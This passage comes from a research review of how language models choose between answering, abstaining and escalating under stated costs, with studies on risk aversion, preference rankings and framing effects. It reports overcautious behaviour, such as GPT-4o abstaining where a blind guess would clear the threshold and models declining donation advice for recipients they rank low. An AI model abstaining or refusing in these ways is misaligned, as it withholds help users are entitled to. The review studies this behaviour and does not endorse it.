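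Two of the four families relied partly on their own estimates, but OLMo 3 mostly accepted the supplied number, so its weak response suggests that it failed to apply the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182, in line with the bare gamble. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 when the answer was shown, yet the threshold barely affected their abstention on ordinary questions. This suggests that a model can apply a threshold to a supplied number without applying it to its own uncertainty.

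Moon also applied the threshold from outside the small models. In a fresh conversation, each model judged whether its answer was correct. Moon took the probability the model gave to "true", rescaled it using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. This let through 46% of answers at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and the accuracy of those answers was 71%, 82% and 89% respectively. The models' own decisions with the "I abstain" line let through 7% to 9% at every threshold. But the outside threshold was clearly better only at 50%, and it depended on suitable questions for the rescaling. When Moon fitted the rescaling to trivia questions and applied it to questions about more obscure subjects, the 75% threshold did worse than always abstaining.

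Training gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at a 30% threshold, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. Rewording the prompt to ask for a reply of a few words made both versions answer about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

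### Evidence that confidence causes abstention

A model might ignore a stated threshold and still abstain because it is unsure. When Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's implicit threshold, they found that confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its wording, or how much relevant text a search could find.

To test for causation, the researchers intervened inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They picked 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference one. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions should make it act more confidently, and subtracting it should make it act less confidently. Gemma abstained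 on 28% of questions without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition.

The intervention clearly changed something that controls abstention, but it is less certain that this was confidence. The two groups differed in how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the difference between them may partly encode a readiness to answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. However, they measure the shift in confidence by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstain option. Because Gemma always gave its most probable reply, this is close to measuring the choice itself.

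The models' own ratings provide evidence without that overlap. In a separate conversation, four models rated how likely their earlier answers were to be right, and these ratings predicted abstention in all four, even after allowing for the confidence implied by the answer probabilities. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The finding therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often.

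Kumaran and colleagues then gave GPT-4o explicit thresholds from 0% to 100%. The prompt told it to estimate its chance of being right without writing the number down, to answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold, and otherwise to choose an option that meant consulting an "oracle" model. Abstention rose with the threshold, unlike in Moon's small models, but it was too high throughout. Apart from an adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the fitted threshold at which GPT-4o abstains half the time is

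1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction would switch where the threshold equals its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switches at a threshold of 46%, so it abstains half the time when it is almost twice as sure as it needs to be. At 60% confidence it switches at about 10%, and even at 100% it switches at 82%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to answer if more than 10% sure. With four options, a blind guess would have cleared that bar.

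Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o weighs errors more heavily than needless abstentions. The oracle may also have contributed. The prompt described it as knowing all the correct answers and stated no penalty for consulting it, so it looks better than any uncertain answer. In this report's terms, choosing the oracle is closer to escalating without a penalty than to abstaining.

Gemma 3 responded differently to the same instructions, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the instructions and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later responsiveness to the threshold therefore depends on this choice of prompt.

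### Rewards for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for error. In their basic scheme, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so the threshold is (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 70%. After each abstention, they made the model give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right. They then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100 for GPT-5 mini, using questions from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts.

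| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | always abstain | 78% | 32% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had no visible effect, even though it raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%. Increasing the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but still not large enough, because a model should never answer when abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number left behaviour nearly unchanged, as it should, but the result would be the same for a model whose behaviour didn't depend on the size of the payoffs.

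This seems to conflict with Moon's result, where raising the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.9 made no difference. Moon interprets that result to mean that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The order of the rewards may also matter. A reward of 40 exceeds the reward for a right answer, while 0.5 and 0.9 do not, so a model that responded only to which outcome has the highest reward would change its behavior at 40 but not between 0.5 and 0.9.

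### Too little abstention and too much

These studies disagree partly because their payoffs differ. A model that abstains on 30% of questions whatever the payoffs will abstain too rarely when the best rate is 80% and too often when it is 5%. GPT-5 mini came close to ignoring the payoffs in Zong and colleagues' test. It withheld about the same share of its wrong answers at a threshold of 99.4% as at 70%, and only a somewhat smaller share at 1.4%, where it should have answered almost every question.

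Models also abstain at different rates under identical conditions. When Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain freely, the four they analysed did so on 27% to 82% of questions. In Moon's test at a 75% threshold, without the extra line, versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of questions and versions of Tulu 3 on 5% or 6%. Models also differ in how much they respond to stated thresholds and costs. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested adjusted to the threshold, but Moon's small models did not. Stated costs also had some effect in the escalation tasks and medical prompts described earlier.

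Question difficulty explains less about how often models abstain than one might expect, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini both abstained less on questions they knew less about. GPT-4o could answer 64% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions correctly and abstained on 57% of them. It was right on about half of the GPQA questions and abstained on 6% of them, despite an 8-point penalty for wrong answers. GPT-5 mini abstained on 44% of PopQA questions with Zong and colleagues' full prompt, which adds principles about honesty, but on hardly any of the much harder questions in HLE.

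Difficulty matters more for the losses that behaviour causes. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence fell only from 94% on GPQA to 89% on HLE, while its calibration gap grew from 6 points to about 50. A model whose confidence behaved like this would abstain too little on the hardest questions even if it followed the threshold exactly.

The form of the prompt fits the pattern better. Kumaran and colleagues' cautionary prompt listed abstaining as a fifth option and asked GPT-4o for a single digit. Wu and colleagues asked it to reason first, so it had usually argued for an answer before it decided whether to give one. RiskEval asked for a best answer outright. These studies also differ in other ways, but Zong and colleagues changed the prompt while keeping the model and the questions the same. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions when simply asked, and 29% when told to say "I don't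 know" if uncertain. Llama 3 8B went from 96% to 0.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from almost 100% to 70%. Fitting a cost ratio to GPT-5 mini's choices would give a low value for the first prompt and a high one for the second, although neither prompt states a penalty for a wrong answer.

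## Lottery choices and preference rankings

A model that escalates more often than the stated costs justify may be giving mistakes extra weight. It may also dislike uncertainty, which would favor escalating because escalating has a fixed cost, while acting may cost nothing or a great deal. Economists call this dislike *risk aversion* and measure it with choices between gambles. A gamble's outcome depends only on chance and not on the model's judgment, so any extra weight on mistakes doesn't affect these choices.

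Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays nothing. The experimenter offers a sure amount instead and raises it in steps until the chooser takes it. The amount at which the chooser switches is their *certainty equivalent*. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches at $10, and a risk-averse chooser switches at a lower amount. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) gives language models lists of such choices and scores each model by how far its certainty equivalents are from the gambles' average payoffs.

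Economists often summarise the answers with a *utility function*, a curve that gives the value of each payoff to the chooser. If that value is the square root of the payoff, the gamble is worth 0.5 × √20 = √5, so the chooser switches at $5. The chooser is risk-averse if the curve flattens as payoffs grow, indifferent to risk if it is a straight line, and risk-seeking if it steepens.

### Two reasons for the same threshold

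If escalating carries a loss of 1 and a mistake carries a loss of 4, an agent that minimises its average loss acts when it is more than 75% confident of being right. If it gives errors double weight, a mistake counts as 8 and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. An agent that gives errors no extra weight but raises every loss to the power 1.5, so that large losses count disproportionately, has the same threshold, because escalating still counts as 1 and a mistake counts as 4 to the power 1.5, which is 8.

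Changing the cost of a mistake separates the two agents:

| Cost of a mistake (escalating costs 1) | Average loss only | Errors weighted double | Losses felt to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% |

The thresholds differ by ten points at a cost of 2 but by less than two points at a cost of 9, a gap that would be hard to detect in noisy choices. To tell the agents apart, the experimenter has to change the ratio of the two costs. Multiplying both by the same number doesn't help, because a mistake costing 40 and a hand-over costing 10 still give a felt ratio of 8. If nobody states the costs, as in the medical cases from which Yamin and colleagues fitted cost ratios, an observer can't tell which agent produced the choices.

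Lottery choices could help distinguish risk aversion from a doubled weight on errors. If an agent with an 87.5% threshold also showed a power of 1.5 in its gambles, risk aversion would completely explain the threshold. If its gambles showed no risk aversion, the doubled weight on errors would be the better explanation. Both inferences assume that the agent has the same attitude to risk in its gambles as in the decisions that revealed its threshold.

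### Risk aversion in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated risk aversion for twelve models. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies), and the model chose one by replying with a single letter and no reasoning.

A language model gives a numerical score to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). It then picks a token with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the temperature sets how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the logit formula. Economists have to infer people's scores from their choices, but the researchers could read the scores of the seven open models directly. They estimated the scores of the five proprietary models from repeated answers.

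Before anything was estimated, the choices were scored on six properties to check whether they were consistent enough to describe with a utility function. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance.

| Property | What a consistent model does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Replies only with a letter on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
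| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse option gradually improves into a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

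The models ranked portfolios sensibly, but their choices also depended on the order and number of options. Reflexivity scores near zero mean that when both options were the same portfolio, a model nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels a constant preference for one letter.

The independence score partly measures how strongly a model prefers anything. It compares odds, which change little when a model's scores barely differ between portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B had the best independence score of the twelve models and reacted to returns about a fortieth as strongly as Gemma 4, which had the worst. When the researchers trained three versions of the Llama model to react with strengths of 1, 2 and 4, the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

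Position had its largest effect on close decisions. In the open models, it never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the portfolios were about equally attractive. An observer estimating a cost ratio relies on these close decisions.

The utility function has one parameter for risk, β. If μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, the value of a portfolio is

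μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A positive β means risk aversion. For example, one portfolio might have a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%. Compared with the safer portfolio, the riskier one has a μ that is 5 higher and a term in brackets that is 875 higher, so a model should prefer it if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. At these values, eight of the models would favour the riskier portfolio and four the safer one.

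Rewording the prompt changed some estimates as much as changing the model did. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact table or in slightly different sentences, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, enough to make it favour the riskier portfolio in the example. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the table, close to ignoring risk, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 throughout. Asking the models to reason first lowered β for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and raised it for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B, so Gemma 2 replaced Ministral as the most risk-averse of the four models tested this way.

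Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the gap in scores implied by the target β and trained the model to reproduce it. They also penalised the model for favouring a letter or reacting to an irrelevant third option. On new pairs, the model trained towards 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the one trained towards 0.0045 had 0.00456. Both estimates are close to their targets. The paper states that each target lies inside the 95% interval, but the reported standard errors put it slightly outside. Training also raised reflexivity from 0.84 to about 0.99. A company can evidently set a model's risk aversion for portfolio choices, but Buchanan and Foster did not test in this experiment whether the setting affects other kinds of decision.

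### Choosing among utility functions

A fitted β is meaningful only if the utility function describes the choices well. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried many functions on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The simplest were linear, power and quadratic curves, and others came from finance. Under *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), a chooser's attitude to winning or losing $10 doesn't depend on how much money they already have, and under *constant relative risk aversion* (CRRA), the same holds for winning or losing 10% of it. The researchers also tried *prospect theory*, a psychological account of human choice that measures gains and losses from a reference point and usually gives losses more weight.

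The models chose between randomly generated gambles, such as one with an even chance of $100 or $200 and one with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The researchers fitted each function to some of the choices and used it to predict others.

| Model | Training | Choices predicted by the best function |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text prediction only | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Text prediction only | 74.9% |
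| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Following instructions | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Following instructions | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH 7B | Mathematics | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Reasoning | 60.1% |

Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The function is therefore little help in predicting the reasoning model's choices, but it predicts those of the two models trained to follow instructions much better, though a model that nearly always took the safer gamble would also be easy to predict. Many of the best functions did not flatten steadily, as they would under textbook risk aversion, so a model could avoid risk at some stakes and seek it at others.

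These differences did not show up on a 13-question scale that financial planners use with clients, where all six models scored as having average risk tolerance. Telling the models to be aggressive or cautious changed the scores a lot, especially for those trained to follow instructions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct went from 22.7 to 44.6 with the aggressive prompts and to 15.9 with the cautious ones.

Getting a model to adopt a particular utility function was harder. When Wang and colleagues put up to 40 example choices in the prompt, the models' new choices matched the target function no better than before. After fine-tuning to prefer the target's choice over the alternative, the models matched 85% to 98% of new choices across six target functions. But the training gambles were about money, and the effect carried over only partly to other areas of life. On a questionnaire, the trained models' answers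 changed most clearly on financial risk and less on health and safety, ethics, recreation and social life.

The choice of function also matters for escalation. The prospect-theory target weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If a prompt assigns a loss of 4 to a mistake and 1 to a hand-over, the factor applies to both and cancels, so the confidence threshold for acting stays at 75%. The same decision can be stated in points, with 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Only the mistake is then a loss, so it counts as −6.75 and the threshold rises to 6.75/7.75, or 87%. (Both thresholds ignore the slight curvature in the target function.) Gambles that contain only gains can't reveal the loss factor.

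### Rankings that predict choices but not effort

Researchers have extended the same methods from money to other kinds of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for noise, and found that more capable models had more consistent rankings. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The value these models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average value of its outcomes than it was in smaller models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

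All of these questions are about which outcome is better. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model would also work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They first fitted seven models' rankings of policies and of numbers of lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. On average, the rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, and never less than 89%.

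The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and named a prize, which was something the sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The prize came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize.

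The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Neither a wider gap between the two outcomes in the ranking nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made a difference. The models did not produce better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with no stated prize.

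The tasks did leave room for better work, and the judges could detect it:

| Change to the prompt | Wins for the changed version |
|---|---|
| Preferred instead of less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

One objection is that the models may not have taken the prizes seriously. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the study, a reader noted that it is hard to make an essay contest realistic when human lives are at stake. The models did write worse when the prize would fund something harmful, which answers the objection in part because it shows they reacted to what the prize was. However, the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a weaker form of refusal. The study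 also did not include the most capable models of its time.

Rankings predict behavior better when the new task is another choice between the same things. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 72 donation recipients, then asked them in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. The advice closely followed the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models helped a user answer reading questions to win money for a recipient, two were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate and two showed no clear difference. The clearest gain was under one percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on agentic web research and computer-security tasks, but they ran too few trials to rule out a small one.

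Their results on refusals bear more directly on escalation. All five models more often declined to give donation advice when they ranked the recipients low, and they usually cited neutrality or the user's right to decide. An agent could similarly hand over a task because it dislikes the task's purpose, and someone fitting a cost ratio to its decisions would then mistake that dislike for a high error cost.

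### From gambles to questions

If an agent's attitude to gambles did carry over to its work, it would affect when the agent asks. Asking, like buying insurance, means accepting a small certain loss to guard against a large uncertain one. In the folder example, a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time and a mistake takes 20. Provided that the reply will be clear, an agent that minimises the average loss asks when it is less than 90% sure of its reading. A risk-averse agent that raises each loss to the power 1.5 before averaging asks when it is less than 96.8% sure, so at 95% it would ask and the first agent would not.

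This prediction is weaker when the user's reply might be unclear, because asking is then a gamble too. The user may spend 2 minutes answering and still lose 20 minutes to a mistake. When the agent is 70% sure and the reply is right only 75% of the time, acting has a lower felt cost than asking for both agents. Predicting the decision therefore requires knowing how reliable the agent expects the reply to be, which a lottery doesn't measure.

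There is little evidence that a model's attitude to risk in lotteries carries over to its decisions as an agent. Lottery prompts state the probabilities and usually present the money as the model's own, whereas an agent has to estimate its chance of being right and spends someone else's time. Wu and colleagues' models declined nearly every unfavourable gamble but answered most questions under the same scoring rules. Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk also differ from one area of life to another.

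Preferences estimated from one task seem to predict behaviour better in similar tasks. Abels and colleagues also gave their models 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences. Preferences estimated from those tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the three games, while estimates from one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. They did not estimate attitudes to risk, but their results support measuring an agent's trade-offs in a task close to the one it will do.

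A lottery result can reasonably predict how the same model will choose between similar gambles when the wording and amount of reasoning are the same. It can also suggest risk aversion as an explanation for a high threshold, which an experimenter can then test by varying how serious a mistake is in the escalation task. But an experimenter can't calculate the threshold from a lottery result, because it contains no information about the weight the model puts on errors. Nor is the result a good reason to expect a more risk-averse model to ask more questions. Writing the decision to escalate as a bet on the agent's own answer would make it more like a lottery choice, but the agent would still have to estimate the odds.

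## Tests with equivalent wordings of the same decision

An agent might treat a mistake as being as bad as 4 hand-overs when the prompt gives the costs in minutes, but as bad as 10 when it presents the same costs as a bet. Each number would then depend on the prompt's wording as much as on the model, and someone who tested only one wording would not discover this. Changes to the reply format altered how often models abstained, and adding a probability to medical prompts made models more decisive, but such changes can alter the task as well as its wording. A cleaner test gives a model the same decision in several framings and checks whether it switches from one option to the other at the same probability in each.

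### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to vote out the werewolves among them, and decided whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and made decisions that depended on which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

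Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for the probability of the event in question, such as the patient having the disease. Two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and the other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case, and they interpret it as the model's belief. For each decision, they fit

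logit(probability of choosing yes) = a + b × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). Each prompt has its own a and b, and b must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model chooses "yes" half the time when the right-hand side is zero. With a = 1.39 and b = 2, that happens at a belief of 33%. The stated probabilities set the scale, because the fit assumes that they equal z on average.

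The researchers then inferred z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined, which supports using elicited beliefs with such models.

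These scores depend only on the order of the cases, so they don't show that a model's costs are stable. A model could choose "yes" above 20% under one wording and above 50% under an equivalent one, and still put every case in the right order under both.

### The same threshold stated three ways

Twelve of the thirteen decisions form four matched triplets, so thresholds can be compared directly. In one triplet, on kidney disease, the first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. The second says that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient. The third offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

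If p is the probability of disease, screening has an expected loss of 1 − p under the stated error costs and not screening has an expected loss of 2p, so the two are equal when p is 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the general rule for converting payoffs into costs, which is to subtract each payoff from the best one available in the same state of the world. Declining the bet forgoes 2 points if the patient is ill, and accepting it loses 1 point if the patient is healthy, so the costs match those in the second prompt.

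None of these decisions includes an option to escalate, so the ratio compares two kinds of error, as M/F did in the medical estimates, and the threshold applies to the probability of the event.

Smolin and Wilder show the fitted thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, had thresholds closest to the instructed values. Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B least closely. The weaker models' thresholds also differed systematically between wordings, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described differently. Even so, under every wording they acted more often as the inferred belief rose. A weak model can therefore have a fairly coherent belief about a case without having a single cost ratio across wordings.

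A constant gap between the belief a model states and the one it acts on would shift all three fitted thresholds by the same amount, so the differences between them would still be correct.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim that the betting effect is irrational, and note that risk aversion could justify it. Declining a bet guarantees a score of zero, whereas both screening and not screening can lead to a loss. Suppose a chooser counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as in the prospect-theory target described earlier. The factor again cancels when the prompt states error costs, so that threshold stays at 33.3%. In the bet, the chooser weighs a gain of 2p against a felt loss of 2.25 × (1 − p), and accepts only above 2.25/4.25, or 52.9%. The same calculation for all four triplets gives:

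| Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm | Matching bet | Instructed threshold | Bet threshold if losses count 2.25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | gain 2, lose 1 | 33.3% | 52.9% |
| 4 | gain 4, lose 1 | 20% | 36.0% |
| 9 | gain 9, lose 1 | 10% | 20.0% |
| 19 | gain 19, lose 1 | 5% | 10.6% |

Checking whether one loss factor fits all four bets would test this explanation. If a model's choices fit a factor of 2 at some odds and 6 at others, this simple form of loss aversion would not explain them.

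The result for GPT-5.6 Terra is good evidence that the model applies stated costs in much the same way however the prompt expresses them. It is weaker evidence about the implicit threshold, because only one decision in each domain had no stated costs, and that decision had only one wording.

### Beliefs that vary with the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model has one belief about a case or a new one each time it reasons. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

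About half of the variation in the probabilities the model gave for a single case came from differences in its preceding reasoning. The rest remained when the reasoning was identical. In a follow-up with all 16 prompts, the probability answers and the decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

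Suppose a model acts whenever its estimated probability that acting is right exceeds 75%, and otherwise escalates. If its reasoning about the same case produces an estimate of 70% on one run and 80% on the next, it escalates the first time and acts the second, although its cost ratio is 4 both times. An observer who took the probability from one run and the decision from the other might pair 80% with escalating, or 70% with acting.

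Such mismatches don't always average out. Suppose the model's beliefs average 60% across cases, and that when the probability it states in a separate conversation rises by ten points, the belief it acts on rises by only 7.5 points on average. When it states 80%, the belief it acts on then averages 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 75%. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, an observer will place a switch that actually happens at 75% at 80%, and infer R = 5 instead of 4.

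The experiment measured variation in beliefs, so it leaves open whether a model's cost ratio also changes from run to run. If the ratio stays fixed, it is reasonable to call the threshold a property of the model, though predicting a single decision also requires the reasoning that preceded it. If the reasoning also changes how the model weighs the consequences, a measured threshold is an average over many runs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* describes a design that helps separate changes in belief from errors in applying the costs. The model states a probability in a fresh conversation, then states another alongside its decision. If the threshold is 33% and the model declines to act after stating 40% and then 25%, its belief has changed. If it declines after stating 40% both times, it has misapplied the costs.

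### Chances of success and chances of failure

A prompt can also describe the same probability in two ways. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 40%. Seven models recommended for or against an action, or answered "uncertain".

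The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the matched groups. It switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. All other changes were to or from "uncertain", the option closest to abstaining. In 1,301 groups, the model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and advised against the action when it read the chance of failure. In another 681, it went from yes to uncertain. Someone who treated "uncertain" as abstaining and fitted a cost ratio would therefore often get a different ratio from each version.

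Models sometimes give different answers even when the wording stays the same. In a smaller test of three models, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different versions. When the prompt gave both probabilities, disagreement between versions fell to 6.7%, about the same as for repeated answers to one version. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced it only to 22.8%.

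Effects were larger in other tests, mostly of older models. Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when outcomes were described as losses than when they were described as gains. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a group vote. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second, which emphasized cooperation more.

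### Actions that move more than stated beliefs

New evidence should change a model's decision only by changing its belief or its view of the costs. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web for information available that day, or decline because nobody could reliably know.

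The models answered 6.5% of the time with the bare question, 14.8% when the prompt added two past prices, and 54.0% when it added a full panel of genuine market indicators. The average distance between their stated probability and 50% grew only from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 with the full panel. With two prices, this distance was smaller than with none, although the models answered more often. Based on these averages, no single threshold on the stated probability fits all three conditions.

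The models acted less boldly than the 48-point rise suggests. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, even one that put the chance at exactly 50%. With the full panel, only 7.5% of all decisions were answers that put the chance at least 15 points from 50%. Most of the models' answers therefore gave the client fairly even odds, which is a much less serious mistake than a confident prediction.

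A separate experiment tested whether the indicators had to be true to make the models answer more often. On 24 price questions, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the technical indicators with values from other dates, and 36.8% when every figure on the panel was false. This shows that the models did not answer because of any real information in the indicators. Responding equally to true and false panels is not a mistake in itself, because the models had no way to detect the substitution.

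The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Three Claude models accounted for most of the rise in the second experiment, as their rate went from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either the genuine or the wholly false one. Three other models answered nearly every time whatever they saw, and four never answered, although one of those four mostly produced output that the scoring program could not read.

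Wording alone changed the answer rate almost as much as the evidence did. When an instruction told the models to classify the question as knowable or unknowable before acting, the answer rate with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. Neither instruction changed the payoffs, but fitting a cost ratio to each set of decisions would give a much higher ratio for the first instruction than for the second.

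### Confidence against bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models from 2024 and 2025 with three kinds of behaviour. In the first test, the models gave their confidence that a future event would happen, then saw the odds on a prediction market and bet up to $100. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the market odds imply 80%, because a bet on the event is overpriced. No model bet on the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time.

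Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic. But the market price is also evidence about the event. A model that starts at 70% might sensibly move to 85% after learning that a crowd of forecasters says 80%, and then bet on the event. Pal and colleagues told the models to bet according to their beliefs but did not ask for those beliefs again after showing the price, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be reasonable updating.

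The models' bets were more consistent across prompts. The direction of the bets correlated at about 90% between prompts to maximise money and prompts to maximise its logarithm, two goals for which the best side to bet on is the same. A model's choices can therefore agree across wordings but match its measured beliefs poorly, and costs fitted to those beliefs would then be wrong for both wordings.

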